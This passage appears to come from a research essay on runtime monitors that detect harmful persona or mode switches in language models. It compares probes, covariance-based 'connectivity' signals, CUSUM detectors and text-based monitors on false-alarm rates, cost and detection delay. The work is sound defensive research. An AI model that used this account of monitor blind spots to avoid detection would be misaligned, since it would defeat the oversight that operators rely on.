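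Whether 8 percent is acceptable depends on what the alarm does. It would be unacceptable if every alarm stopped an agent's work. If an alarm only leads the operator to put a few test questions to a copy of the conversation, the operator questions about 1 percent of conversations instead of all. Suppose this second check also catches 90 percent of switches and wrongly confirms 1 percent of false alarms, with errors independent of the first check's. It would confirm 81 real switches and about ten false ones, so 89 percent of the confirmed alarms would be right. The second check would have to use different evidence, since a sudden change of topic could cause false alarms in two connectivity measures at once.

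### The cost of half a million pairs

Projecting an activation onto one direction, such as the Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues, takes 4,096 multiplications per token in Llama-3.1-8B. Gao found that recording the activations of one layer in a 7-billion-parameter model added no measurable delay for a single request and 0.067 percent for eight at once.

The 523,776 pairs of heads in the same Llama model need over a hundred times as many multiplications, but still far fewer than the model itself performs. Each conversation also needs about 2 megabytes for the running sums and another megabyte for the activity in the latest 256 tokens. A server could store that, but storing the sums for a transcoder's units would be hard, because their 134 million pairs per layer would take more than 500 megabytes for every conversation. Using a separate model to read the text takes a lot of computation, because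 it has to process every step again. Schirmer and colleagues tried to avoid this by using the word probabilities of the model that writes the text. At a false-alarm limit of 30 percent, they caught only about half of the wrong solutions, while the separate model caught over 90 percent.

The larger cost of half a million pairs is the labelled data needed to learn which of them matter. The most promising reduction follows from the CUSUM formula for covariance. A researcher can approximate its matrix with a few directions *u<sub>k</sub>* and weights *a<sub>k</sub>*, so that the evidence becomes

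$$\ell_t\approx c+\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_k\,(u_k^{\mathsf T}z_t)^2$$

where *c* is a constant. With ten directions and 1,024 heads, this takes about 10,000 multiplications, roughly the cost of two or three ordinary probes. It never forms the pairs, but it works only if the modes differ mainly along a few directions.

Another way to reduce the number of pairs is to start with fewer series. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) gives each layer one score for how unusually its hidden state changes from the layer before, then combines the scores using their covariances. A model with 32 layers would have at most 496 pairs of scores. A researcher could also track a handful of readings with known meanings, such as harmfulness and preference, whose relation may reverse under an "evil" persona. This version would be the easiest to interpret,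 but it could miss modes that nobody had thought of.

Li and Li avoid the matrix of pairs by comparing tokens with each other. But their measure weights all pairs equally, so training can't reduce the weight of pairs that change with the topic. *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) reduces the matrix to its largest correlation. That seems a poor choice for activations, because a few extreme tokens can create a very large correlation on their own.

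### What connectivity would have to add

Suppose a probe already provides *D*<sub>1</sub> nats per token, and connectivity adds *D*<sub>2</sub> nats that the probe doesn't already provide. The delay of a combined detector is then about

$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{D_1+D_2}$$

With a probe at 0.2 nats and one false alarm per million tokens, the delay is 69 tokens. Another 0.05 nats from connectivity would shorten it to 55, a small gain for a more complicated monitor. If the probe provides no evidence, the same 0.05 nats would allow an alarm after 276 tokens where there would otherwise be none. A connectivity detector is therefore most valuable for switches that leave the level of activity unchanged, and researchers should report its results on those switches separately.

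Itkin's study gives limited evidence that second-order signals can help. A CUSUM based on feature covariances caught 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the best classifier that scored single tokens, with a 95 percent interval of 3 to 10 points, but only texts from open-weight models showed the improvement. Itkin also tried a more flexible rule that tested for a shift in the mean of the network's 64 internal values, in any direction. It caught only 22 percent of onsets, compared with 31 percent for the network's ordinary score, because the extra noise required a higher threshold. A shift in the mean is a first-order change, but a detector free to use any of half a million correlations would have the same problem on a larger scale.

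Gao notes that because a model computes its activations from the text, an ideal reader with the same text could match any activation monitor. Real readers fall short, and adding activations to a text-based monitor helped it catch 26 percentage points more high-stakes requests at the 5 percent threshold. At the 10 percent threshold, the gain was only 8 points, which could have been due to chance. Adding activations didn't help in AgentDojo. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), which applies CUSUM to an agent's visible behaviour, acknowledges that activations work better for anyone who has the weights.

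A direct test would compare three detectors on the same held-out conversations. One would combine a probe with a text-based monitor, one would use connectivity alone, and one would use all three signals. Each would have the same limit on false alarms per conversation, and the researchers would fix every threshold before looking at the test results. They would then count how many switches each detector caught and missed, and how many tokens it took to catch them. If the detector with all three signals did no better than the probe and text-based monitor, an operator would have no reason to measure connectivity.
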